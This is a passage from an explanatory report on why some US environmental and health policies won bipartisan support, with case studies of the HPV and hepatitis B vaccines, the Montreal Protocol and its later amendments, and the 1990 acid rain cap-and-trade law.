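When the parties have equal reputations, the second term is zero and more attention drives them apart. With a reputation gap of 20 points, the result is 0.41 − 0.60 = −0.19, so more attention brings them together. The effect reverses at a gap of about 14 points.

These figures are rough because there are only 89 observations, and the study's text and table differ on the size of the effect. According to the text, a typical increase in the reputation gap narrows the party gap by nearly 30 points on the most prominent issues, but the coefficients in the table imply about 4 points. The gap narrows in both, but the evidence does not support the claim that attention alone makes a partisan issue bipartisan.

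Education is the best evidence for the theory. In 1994, as congressional Republicans prepared to abolish the Department of Education, 70% of Americans called the department "very necessary." President Clinton made schools a priority and attacked Republican cuts. Education rose from 23rd among voters' concerns in the 1980 election to second in 1996 and first in 2000. Democrats led on the issue by 17 points in 1996 and 20 in 1998.

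After losing the 1996 presidential election, Republicans changed course, agreeing to more than $7 billion in extra funding in 1997 and proposing their own ambitious school plan in 1999. George W. Bush then campaigned on reform, and his No Child Left Behind Act closely resembled a proposal by Clinton. By 2002 the Democratic lead had shrunk to 3 points. Jochim notes that the organized groups had not changed sides beforehand, so competition between them is unlikely to explain the shift.

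Lee's account explains why Republicans wanted a deal better than it explains why Democrats agreed to one. By helping Bush, Democrats lost most of their lead on one of their best issues, and by her reasoning the risk of such a loss should have led them to refuse. Perhaps they wanted the money and the standards more than the campaign issue. Either way, a bipartisan vote requires the stronger party to agree, not just the weaker party to want a compromise.

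Public attention also stops helping if opinion shifts. During the 1993 debate over Clinton's health care plan, Republican leaders at first offered modest reforms because they feared looking obstructive. An expensive campaign by interest groups then reduced public support for the plan, and Republicans could oppose it outright. In the 2011 payroll tax dispute, opinion moved the other way. The public trusted Obama over congressional Republicans by almost two to one, and House Republicans gave in.

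### When quiet helps and when attention helps

The two theories can both be right because they are partly about different kinds of attention. Yglesias and Bazelon mean news coverage of a bill and of who wins if it passes. Jochim means how many voters consider an issue the most important one. She compared *New York Times* coverage with voters' answers and found a close correlation only for energy. For the other issues, the correlation was 0.35 or lower.

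Climate change probably suffered because it got a lot of the first kind of attention and little of the second. The environment had the largest average reputation gap of Jochim's six issues, with Democrats ahead by 23 points. But only a few percent of people ever named it as the top problem, so Republicans had little to fear from voters. Meanwhile, the news carried plenty of party cues. Her data stop before Gore's film, so applying her theory to later years is a guess, though it fits what Merkley and Stecula found.

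A bill seems to benefit most from obscurity when no strong groups oppose it and members of both parties can claim credit for it. Public attention seems to help most when a large part of the public cares about the issue, clearly prefers one side, and distrusts one party on it. Between these cases, voters can see enough coverage to learn which side their party is on but not care enough to make either party compromise.

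The public can also know about a hazard but hear little about the legislation to address it. Many Americans had heard of surprise medical bills, the large charges that patients receive from doctors outside their insurance network. Brown Political Review notes that the problem had drawn a lot of coverage, but that work on the No Surprises Act, which banned the practice, drew little. Members of Congress had a reason to act, and few voters saw the legislation as a victory for either party.

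### The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

The vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both prevent a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, liver cancer in the case of hepatitis B and cervical cancer in the case of HPV. The legal scholar Dan Kahan compared how the two vaccines reached the public in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013).

In 1991 federal health advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. Over the following years, most states began requiring it for school or child care, with little political dispute. Parents mostly heard about it from their child's doctor, as one of many routine shots.

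In 2006 regulators approved the HPV vaccine, at first only for girls and women, and federal advisers recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Its manufacturer, Merck, quickly lobbied states to require it for school. In early 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas ordered a mandate, which the state's legislature overturned within months. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine in news stories about sex, parental rights and a drug company's influence. Kahan argues that the vaccine could have followed the same path as the hepatitis B vaccine if Merck had not rushed it into state politics.

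An earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports the part of this argument about messengers. They showed about 1,500 Americans arguments for and against HPV vaccination and attributed them to invented experts with recognizable cultural values. Readers divided more sharply over the vaccine's risks when each argument came from the kind of expert people would expect to make it, and the division shrank when the experts swapped sides.

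The comparison does show that neither sexual transmission nor a school mandate is enough to make a vaccine partisan. Hepatitis B is sexually transmitted, and states required the vaccine for school without making it a political flash point. That qualifies a warning published by the Breakthrough Institute that mandates risk turning vaccines into flash points.

But the vaccines differed in more than how they were introduced. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth as well as through sex, so a doctor could recommend the vaccine for a baby without mentioning sex. The HPV vaccine was for girls about to become teenagers, which made the subject hard to avoid. It also arrived 15 years later, when the parties were further apart and cable news and the internet reached more homes. Because there are only two cases and they differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of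 the dispute Merck's campaign caused.

The HPV dispute was partly a fight among Republicans. Perry's strongest critics included social conservatives in his own party, who attacked him over the order again when he ran for president in 2011. The hepatitis B vaccine eventually became political too. In December 2025 a federal vaccine committee, whose members Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed that year, voted to stop recommending a dose at birth for every newborn.

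## Ozone depletion: a remedy whose benefits far exceeded its cost

In March 1988 a Democratic-controlled Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that a Republican president had negotiated, with no votes against it. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. People who want action on climate change have long looked to this episode for lessons. The agreement was harder to reach than the vote suggests, because the main American fight took place inside the Reagan administration.

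Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then loses it to a loose oxygen atom (O):

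Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

### From spray cans to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this process in 1974. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while a DuPont executive told senators that the theory was "purely speculative." In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that might damage the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The next year the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch propellants and nobody depended on these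 sprays.

Progress then stopped for several years. Reagan took office in 1981, and the scientific estimates of ozone loss became less alarming. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983, after Reagan replaced the head of the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community refused, partly because British and other European companies exported CFCs.

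In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Formal negotiations on limits began in December 1986. In September 1987 countries agreed in Montreal to freeze CFC use and then halve it by 1998. This was a compromise between an American proposal to cut 95% and a European proposal for only a freeze.

Sources differ on when Reagan submitted the treaty to the Senate. The index of the Congressional Record dates his message to December 21, 1987. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988) records that the Senate approved the treaty 83–0 on March 14, 1988, and Reagan signed the ratification document on April 5. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, says he submitted the treaty in April, probably confusing submission with ratification.

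The party gap on that vote was zero, but an earlier vote on the treaty's strength is better evidence of agreement. In 1987, before Reagan settled the American position, the Senate voted 80–2 to ask him to seek an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least 50%, and the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals. Senators of both parties endorsed a stronger remedy than much of Reagan's cabinet wanted.

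### The fight inside the administration

A treaty would require new regulations at home, so the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet group chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, debated what American negotiators should seek. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House fellow on the council's staff, questioned whether the science justified a deep cut. He warned that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

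Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition. He argued that important producing countries might stay out of the treaty and that substitutes might prove unsafe or expensive (Militello, 2019, *The Battle of Montreal*). He wanted all countries to bear the same burden, and he wanted to postpone controls until scientists agreed. He drew ridicule when the press reported that he had suggested hats and sunscreen instead of a treaty (Waxman, 2019, *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed*).

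Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese that reversing course could reopen the whole negotiation, and asked him to take the dispute to Reagan "without further delay." Meese answered that the cabinet should first hear all views. Reagan met the council on June 18 and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers.

Six days later he saw the Domestic Policy Council's memo, which set out ten questions and each agency's position. The council was unanimous on five of them. Every agency, including Hodel's, supported a freeze at 1986 levels and the long-term aim of removing the threat to the ozone layer. The agencies disagreed most about how far to go after the freeze, and whether further cuts should happen automatically. On four of the disputed questions, Interior opposed the State Department and the EPA:

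| Question | Option Reagan approved | Agencies in favor besides State and the EPA | Interior's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | When enough producing and consuming countries join, in the US delegation's judgment | 3 | When enough producing countries join, under a fixed formula |
| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | Do not seek it | 4 | Seek it |
| First cut, 20% | Automatic, unless two-thirds of member countries vote to stop it | 5, plus 2 that wanted an exception for one chemical | Only if a majority of members vote for it |
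| Second cut, 30% | Automatic, unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 0 | Do not schedule it |

Interior agreed with State and the EPA on the fifth question, whether to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. On all ten questions, Reagan initialed the option that State and the EPA supported. The White House chose not to publicize the decision.

The memo is useful evidence because it separates the hazard from the remedy. Some officials still doubted the science but accepted enough of it to support a freeze. If a Republican president had backed Hodel on the second cut, senators would have had to choose between their earlier resolution and a weaker treaty, and the later vote might have split them.

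### The hundred-to-one estimate

On May 15, 1987, a month before Reagan's decision, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers sent the Domestic Policy Council a short analysis of the proposed cuts. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, started from the EPA's projections of ozone loss and skin cancer. A freeze followed by a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. He put the economic benefit at about $1,328 billion and the cost at no more than $13 billion, so

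**benefit-cost ratio = 1,328 ÷ 13 ≈ 100**

The second cut, of 30%, would prevent another 78,700 deaths and add $106 billion in benefits. Moore thought it also seemed worthwhile, though its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller.

Dividing the benefits by the deaths avoided gives about $1.3 million per death, in 1987 dollars. Moore described his values for a life and for future benefits as standard, but many of these deaths lay decades ahead, and the result depended on how much weight the analysts gave to people not yet born. Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. A benefit of $1 million that arrives in 80 years is worth about $20,000 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about $450,000 at 1%. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) explains that officials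 knowingly adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. DeCanio argues that any reasonable comparison based on that principle favored regulation.

Moore called his figure a lower bound because it left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and damage to anything other than health. But he also assumed that people wouldn't change their behavior, so the figure could still have been too high. Fewer people would have died if Americans had responded to stronger sunlight by covering up, as Hodel reportedly suggested, or if doctors had become better at treating skin cancer. Critics in the administration raised the same objection to the EPA's longer projections, some of which ran to 2165.

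These doubts matter less here because the benefits would have been about twice the cost even at one-fiftieth of Moore's estimate. Few proposed regulations have so much room for error, and this margin made the dispute over the exact science less important to the decision.

The EPA's own figures were similar. It estimated that the protocol would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits for $21 billion in costs. Making the same cuts alone would bring $1,373 billion in benefits for the same cost. Acting alone was therefore well worth it, but it would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected 50% of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if the United States acted alone, and 1.2% under the treaty.

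It is less certain how much the analysis changed minds. The council was initially skeptical of regulation, so its support probably carried weight with other conservatives. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study "a major break" in the debate. But he was on the winning side, and the June memo shows that most agencies still opposed an automatic second cut a month after Moore sent his figures. The declassified records do not show what settled the matter for Reagan between June 18 and June 24.

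### The comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein argues that costs and benefits to the United States explain why it led the world on ozone but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He cites a prominent estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would most likely cost the United States $325 billion, more than ten times the EPA's estimate for the Montreal Protocol. Without international trading in emission permits, the cost could reach $852 billion. Prominent analyses put the American benefits far below the cost, partly because developing countries could keep increasing their emissions. Sunstein's claim is about what officials believed at the time, and he doesn't endorse any particular set of numbers.

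Senate votes on obligations for developing countries support his view. The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave those countries a ten-year grace period. In 1997 it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period as developed ones. Senators seem to have tolerated an unequal burden when the American share was cheap.

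When benefits far exceed costs, it is also easier for the countries that gain to pay others to cooperate. Rich countries could afford to compensate poorer ones for giving up CFCs, and they set up a fund that initially provided $400 million. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that such a deal is harder for climate change, because the likely victims are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop.

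Democrats and Republicans voted together in both cases, for one treaty and against the other. Costs and benefits can explain why the United States accepted one remedy and rejected the other, but not why the parties' voters later moved so far apart on climate change. The cues from party leaders that Merkley and Stecula studied explain that better.

National totals also leave out who gains and who pays. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commenter on Sunstein's paper objected that governments don't act only on total costs and benefits. A few chemical companies could have fought hard to avoid a share of $13 billion, while a million people who would otherwise die of skin cancer, many of them unborn, could not organize. Any explanation of the agreement must also cover why the companies didn't fight harder.

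### Producers, courts and substitutes

In 1980 about 500 American producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against regulation. But by 1986 the Alliance supported an international agreement, and DuPont, the largest producer, backed a worldwide freeze.

Part of the reason was the threat of American rules that would not apply to foreign competitors. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA to make it use its powers under the 1977 law. In the June memo, Reagan's advisers warned that without a treaty, Congress and the courts might require the United States to make cuts alone, which would put American companies at a disadvantage and fail to protect the ozone layer. A company that expected regulation anyway was better off with a treaty that also bound European producers. Officials who disliked regulation could use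 the same argument.

Producers also hoped to sell the replacements. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that technical progress came before political agreement. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the protocol, the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division called the opportunity a "billion-pound market." Some European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes before the talks.

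The dates show that companies knew of possible substitutes well before 1987, but knowing how to make a chemical is different from having a product ready to sell. In December 1987 the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty. The Alliance praised them, but its director, Kevin Fay, told the Los Angeles Times, in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, that some uses still had no suitable alternative. He expected the rules to double the price of CFCs and cost the industry $5.5 billion by 2010.

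Regulation and technology seem to have reinforced each other. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted in Dialogue Earth, compares them to the chicken and the egg. Companies had little reason to develop expensive substitutes while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, and governments hesitated to ban chemicals that nobody could replace. The State Department and the EPA defended the second cut by arguing that companies could meet a 20% cut by recycling and conserving CFCs, but that another 30% would give them a reason to develop replacements.

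Industry's interests therefore explain why there was little opposition to some kind of treaty, but they don't fully explain how strong the treaty was. In the months before Montreal, producers held that a freeze might be justified but reductions were not, and Reagan went further than they asked him to.

### Fear of skin cancer, and Reagan himself

Ozone loss threatened people with a familiar disease, skin cancer, and satellite images of the Antarctic hole made it easy to picture. Sunstein gives these factors some weight, especially in explaining why shoppers gave up aerosols. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in 1987, later told Waxman that people could visualize the hole more easily than runaway climate change.

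Public concern was weaker than this account implies. Dialogue Earth cites a poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. It trailed farm runoff and contaminated tap water, yet the United States had already signed the treaty. Fear may have mattered more in the 1970s, when it helped produce the aerosol ban and the law that later exposed the EPA to lawsuits.

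Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole affected the negotiations. Sunstein quotes a study that credits it with transforming them. Militello thinks the 1985 paper had a negligible effect, and gives more credit to years of work by American scientists and the EPA. The United States had already supported international controls in 1983, so the discovery can't have started that policy. It might still have strengthened American support, since producers changed their position the year after the discovery.

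Reagan had skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. Shultz suggested that this, together with his love of riding outdoors, helped Reagan understand the danger, though this can't be tested. General concern for the environment is unlikely to explain Reagan's support, since his administration refused to act on acid rain. Thomas recalled that Reagan was most supportive once businesses were in favor and had a market for alternatives.

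Whatever his reasons, his choice affected how both parties responded. The Democrats who controlled the Senate had already asked for strong action, so they couldn't easily turn against a treaty he championed, though Frances Lee's work would predict that they'd resist it. Republican senators could support their own president, and neither party's voters received a cue to oppose the treaty.

### After Montreal

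Countries kept strengthening the agreement for several years. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and George H.W. Bush (1991) asked the Senate to approve the accompanying amendment. In 1992 he called for a faster phaseout, and the main producers supported him, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. President Clinton submitted another amendment in 1993. Rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996.

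Some conservatives had begun to object to the cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* estimated that replacing CFCs in American refrigeration and air conditioning would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. That range isn't directly comparable with Moore's $13 billion, because he analyzed the first step, a partial cut, and the institute analyzed a full phaseout. But even the top of the range is less than a tenth of the benefits Moore expected from the partial cut.

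In 1995, after Republicans won control of the House, Representative Tom DeLay introduced a bill to repeal the phaseout, and Representative John Doolittle introduced one to delay it. Neither bill passed. By then chemical companies had built factories for the substitutes, so a repeal would have hurt businesses that had complied. Once companies have invested in a remedy, some of them have a reason to defend it, which protects it in a different way than the original bargain did.

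That protection was weaker for methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The protocol required rich countries to stop using it by 2005, except for uses they could show were critical. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. In a 2010 article comparing the two phaseouts, the sociologist Brian Gareau attributed much of the delay to the protection of American agriculture. The farmers faced higher costs and, unlike DuPont, had no substitute to sell. The case suggests that a treaty's reputation and past success do little to win over an organized group that expects to lose from its next step.

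The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs, including DuPont's HFC-134a, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the Montreal Protocol to reduce them. President Obama's administration negotiated the amendment, and President Trump's did little to advance it. Meanwhile a court struck down EPA rules on HFCs, which was one reason Congress took up the issue itself, according to E&E News in *Senate gets HFC phase-down pact, but ratification uncertain*.

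The result was the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which requires an 85% cut in the production and import of HFCs by 2036. Congress passed it as part of a large spending and pandemic relief package, which Trump signed, so there was no final vote on HFCs alone. American manufacturers wanted the law because they sold the next generation of refrigerants and equipment. Its sponsors also had to settle a dispute over whether it would override state rules. They agreed to restrict those rules only for certain essential uses and only for a limited number of years.

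The Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment itself in September 2022. During the debate, Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, the senior Republican on the environment committee, reminded colleagues that the United States already had the domestic authority to carry it out. Business groups including the Chamber of Commerce supported ratification. The amendment passed 69–27, with all 48 Democrats who voted and 21 of the 48 Republicans in favor. The party gap was

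**100 × | 48/48 − 21/48 | ≈ 56 points**

Most Republicans voted against the later treaty, so the vote was not bipartisan, although enough of them supported it to reach the two-thirds majority that treaties require. In 1988 there had been no gap between the parties on the original treaty. Industry supported both treaties, and the later one was cheap and demanded little that American law didn't already require. The most obvious difference is that the later treaty concerned climate change, which had by then divided the parties.

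In 2025 Trump's EPA proposed to relax limits on HFCs in some new refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment and to postpone several deadlines. The agency can change such rules for particular products, but the overall cut is set by the 2020 law, which only Congress can repeal.

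## Acid rain: a market-based remedy and its later loss of Republican support

The Reagan administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol but refused for eight years to limit the pollution that causes acid rain. Coal-fired power plants release sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form sulfuric and nitric acids. By the 1980s many Americans and Canadians feared these acids were killing forests and the fish in their lakes. In 1990 large majorities of both parties passed a law that let power companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Two decades later, when Democrats proposed the same kind of market for greenhouse gases, almost every House Republican voted against it.

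### A dispute between regions

An earlier effort to clean the air had made acid rain worse. In the 1970s the federal government limited sulfur dioxide in local air, and utilities complied partly by building more than 400 tall smokestacks. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that the stacks reduced pollution nearby but released the gas so high that it came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

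Many of the biggest polluters were plants along the Ohio River, in a region that relied heavily on coal. The acid fell on the Northeast and Canada. The people who would pay for cleaner plants therefore lived in different places from those who would benefit, and both groups included Democrats and Republicans. Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, blocked acid rain bills for years as majority leader to protect his state's miners, according to the Roanoke Times. Senators George Mitchell, a Maine Democrat, and John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, wanted controls.

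The coal industry was divided too. A utility could install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from a plant's exhaust, or switch to low-sulfur coal. Scrubbers would keep high-sulfur mines in business, while switching would move jobs to low-sulfur mines, some of them in the same state. Byrd expected West Virginia to lose, but Representative Nick Rahall, a Democrat from the south of the state, expected demand for his district's low-sulfur coal to rise (U.S. Congressman Nick Rahall's *Acid Rain Bill Clears Final Hurdles* (1990)). Jochim's tests left out this kind of split, in which neither party could take a side without abandoning some of its own members.

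### Why Reagan treated acid rain differently from ozone

Reagan's stated reason was that the science was unsettled. Di Gregorio (2024), in *The American Presidency's Discretionary Power*, recounts that Reagan kept asking for more research after the National Academy of Sciences warned of serious harm in 1981. In January 1984, after meeting governors of affected states, Reagan wrote in his diary that he still wasn't convinced pollution caused acid rain. He also called the remedy "terribly expensive."

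Reagan's officials also had doubts about the science on ozone, so scientific doubt alone can't explain the difference. The two hazards differed more in who would gain from a remedy. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and the ozone treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Midwestern utilities had no comparable product to sell. An agreement with Canada would have required American power plants to make costly emissions cuts, and Byrd complained that Canada was asking for "a major sacrifice in the livelihoods of millions of our citizens."

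Reagan also had no estimate for acid rain like the hundred-to-one ratio of benefits to costs that his economists produced for ozone. Even in 1990, some studies estimated that the benefits of acid rain controls would roughly equal the costs. Nobody in Reagan's administration pressed for those controls the way the State Department and the EPA pressed for action on ozone. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA and fought for a strong ozone treaty, agreed with Reagan that research on acid rain was incomplete.

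### What broke the deadlock

While campaigning for president in 1988, George H.W. Bush broke with Reagan by promising to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by millions of tons. After the election, Byrd stepped down as Senate majority leader and Mitchell replaced him, so control of the Senate's agenda passed from a senator from a high-sulfur coal state to one from a state downwind.

The third change was a new proposal for how to make the cuts. Senators Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored Project 88, a study of how markets could reduce the cost of protecting the environment. Its late-1988 report recommended tradable emissions permits to reduce acid rain. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that employed economists, then helped White House staff design the program. Other environmentalists objected to selling a right to pollute, but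 the Fund accepted trading in return for a firm limit on total emissions.

Bush announced his plan in June 1989 to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins say that officials chose this target largely because they believed cuts beyond it would be much more expensive. The number also had to be large enough to satisfy environmentalists and count as keeping Bush's promise.

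Agreement on the target didn't settle the rest of the bill, which also covered smog, car exhaust and toxic chemicals. In January 1990 Bush threatened to veto the Senate version because of its cost. According to *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Garrett and Winner, 1992), Mitchell then withdrew the bill from the floor, negotiated privately with administration officials and other senators for a month, and returned in March with a cheaper version. The privacy may have helped, as the Secret Congress theory suggests, but the bill was prominent and the president was publicly identified with it.

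### The votes in 1990

The Senate passed the bill 89–11 on April 3. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* shows that all five Democrats who voted no came from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, which had high-sulfur coal or plants that burned it. The six Republicans who voted no came from Idaho, Utah, Wyoming, Oklahoma and North Carolina. Wyoming expected to sell more low-sulfur coal under the bill, so regional interest explains the Democratic votes much better than the Republican ones.

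An amendment five days earlier had come much closer to dividing the parties. Byrd wanted $500 million, down from the $1.3 billion he first requested, to provide up to three years of benefits to workers who lost their jobs because of the bill, mainly coal miners. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) put the expected losses at 3,000 to 5,000 mining jobs, while the EPA, cited in the Bangor Daily News, thought as many as 15,000 high-sulfur coal mining jobs could be lost by 2000.

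The White House said Bush would veto the bill if the amendment passed, and Mitchell and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, worked to defeat it. Bush telephoned nine senators. Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, switched his vote during the roll call after the White House chief of staff guaranteed the veto. Another likely supporter missed the vote because bad weather delayed his flight. The amendment failed 49–50. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 47* gives the party totals.

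| Vote in 1990 | Tally | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, aid to coal miners | 49–50 | 38 of 54 (70%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 46 points |
| Senate, passage | 89–11 | 50 of 55 (91%) | 39 of 45 (87%) | 4 points |
| House, passage | 401–21 | 96% | 87% | About 9 points |

The House percentages, from Schmalensee and Stavins, appear to count absent members as not in favor, so the gap among those who voted was probably a little smaller.

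The miners' amendment is the more revealing vote because its outcome was uncertain. Most Democrats, unlike most Republicans, were willing to risk the bill to compensate miners. If one more senator had voted yes and Bush had kept his word, the bill could have died, and acid rain might now look like an issue the parties could not settle.

The House voted 274–146 for a smaller aid program, with up to $250 million over five years for workers in any industry who lost jobs or hours because of the law, the Los Angeles Times reported. The final bill kept a version of it, passed the House 401–25 and the Senate 89–10, and became law in November.

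### How trading lowers the cost

Under cap and trade, the government sets a limit on total emissions (the cap) and issues permits that add up to it. In the acid rain program, each permit, called an allowance, covered one ton of sulfur dioxide. A company needed an allowance for every ton it emitted and paid a $2,000 fine for each ton it couldn't cover. It could buy allowances, sell spare ones or save them for later years.

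Suppose two power plants each emit 30,000 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total by 20,000 tons. It gives each plant 20,000 allowances. The western plant is close to low-sulfur coal and can cut emissions for $100 a ton. The eastern plant would need a scrubber, which would cut them for $500 a ton.

| | Western plant | Eastern plant | Total cut | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 10,000 tons × $100 = $1 million | 10,000 tons × $500 = $5 million | 20,000 tons | $6 million |
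| With trading | 20,000 tons × $100 = $2 million | No cut | 20,000 tons | $2 million |

With trading, the western plant makes the whole cut and has 10,000 allowances left over. If it sells them to the eastern plant for $300 each, it receives $3 million and comes out $1 million ahead, instead of paying $1 million. The eastern plant pays $3 million instead of $5 million. Each plant is $2 million better off, for a total saving of $4 million. At real plants, each further ton usually costs more to remove than the last, so most would make some cuts themselves.

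The saving depends on how much the plants' costs differ. If the eastern plant could cut emissions for $150 a ton, equal cuts would cost $2.5 million in total, and trading would save only $500,000.

The program began in 1995 with the 263 generating units that polluted most. In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel units in the continental United States. The expanded program capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

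### Free allowances as side payments

Congress could have auctioned the allowances. It gave nearly all of them away, which let it compensate regions that expected to lose.

In the example, suppose Congress moves 5,000 allowances from the western plant to the eastern one. The western plant can still cut emissions more cheaply, so it still makes the whole cut. But it now sells 5,000 allowances instead of 10,000, which saves the eastern plant $1.5 million at the western plant's expense. The air is just as clean and the total cost is the same. As long as trading is easy, members of Congress can bargain over who gets the allowances without weakening the cap or making it more expensive to meet.

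The basic allocation followed a formula that Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits*, set out. From 2000,

**annual allowances = 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu × average annual fuel use in 1985–87 ÷ 2,000**

where fuel use is in millions of Btu, a unit of heat, and dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. A plant that had burned 40 million million-Btu of coal a year would get 24,000 allowances. In the first phase, the rate was a more generous 2.5 pounds, which would have given the same plant 50,000. At $150 each, a typical price in the early 2000s, the full annual supply of 8.95 million allowances was worth about $1.3 billion.

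Members then bargained over exceptions. Senator Herb Kohl of Wisconsin got a cutoff date moved back by a year so that two utilities in his state would qualify for allowances. On the day it passed the bill, the Senate gave more allowances to utilities in Florida, one in Michigan, one in Wisconsin, and certain utilities in Ohio, among others. Garrett and Winner record that the conference committee added still more recipients and called the changes "technical."

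Bonus allowances went to the regions with the most to lose. In the first phase, plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 a year, worth $30 million at $150 each. Utilities that installed scrubbers received allowances from another reserve of 3.5 million, which helped high-sulfur coal producers keep their customers. Electricity customers also stood to benefit, because state regulators set prices according to cost and Congress expected them to pass on the value of the free allowances.

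These payments probably reduced opposition but didn't end it. Both senators from Illinois, both from West Virginia and one from Ohio still voted against the bill in April. The allowances belonged to power companies, so they did little for miners whose employers lost their customers.

### Emissions, health and cost

Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity generation from coal grew 25%. Nearly every company complied, and emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

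The program caused only part of the decline. Congress had deregulated railroads in 1976 and 1980, and cheaper freight made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana affordable in the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to the railroads and two-thirds to the program. Utilities installed many of the scrubbers added after 2005 in response to plans for stricter rules.

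The benefits were far larger than anyone predicted. Later studies put them at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against annual costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% came, unexpectedly, from people breathing fewer fine sulfate particles, which can be deadly. Lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. Congress had therefore agreed to act on acid rain when it accounted for only a small part of the harm from the emissions. It also acted without seeing the wide margin of benefits over costs that officials had seen on ozone, so a bipartisan vote doesn't require one.

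How much money trading saved is less clear. Schmalensee and Stavins report savings of 15% to 90% compared with various kinds of conventional regulation. Both helped shape the policy, Stavins as director of Project 88 and Schmalensee as one of Bush's economic advisers, but they also point out the program's flaws.

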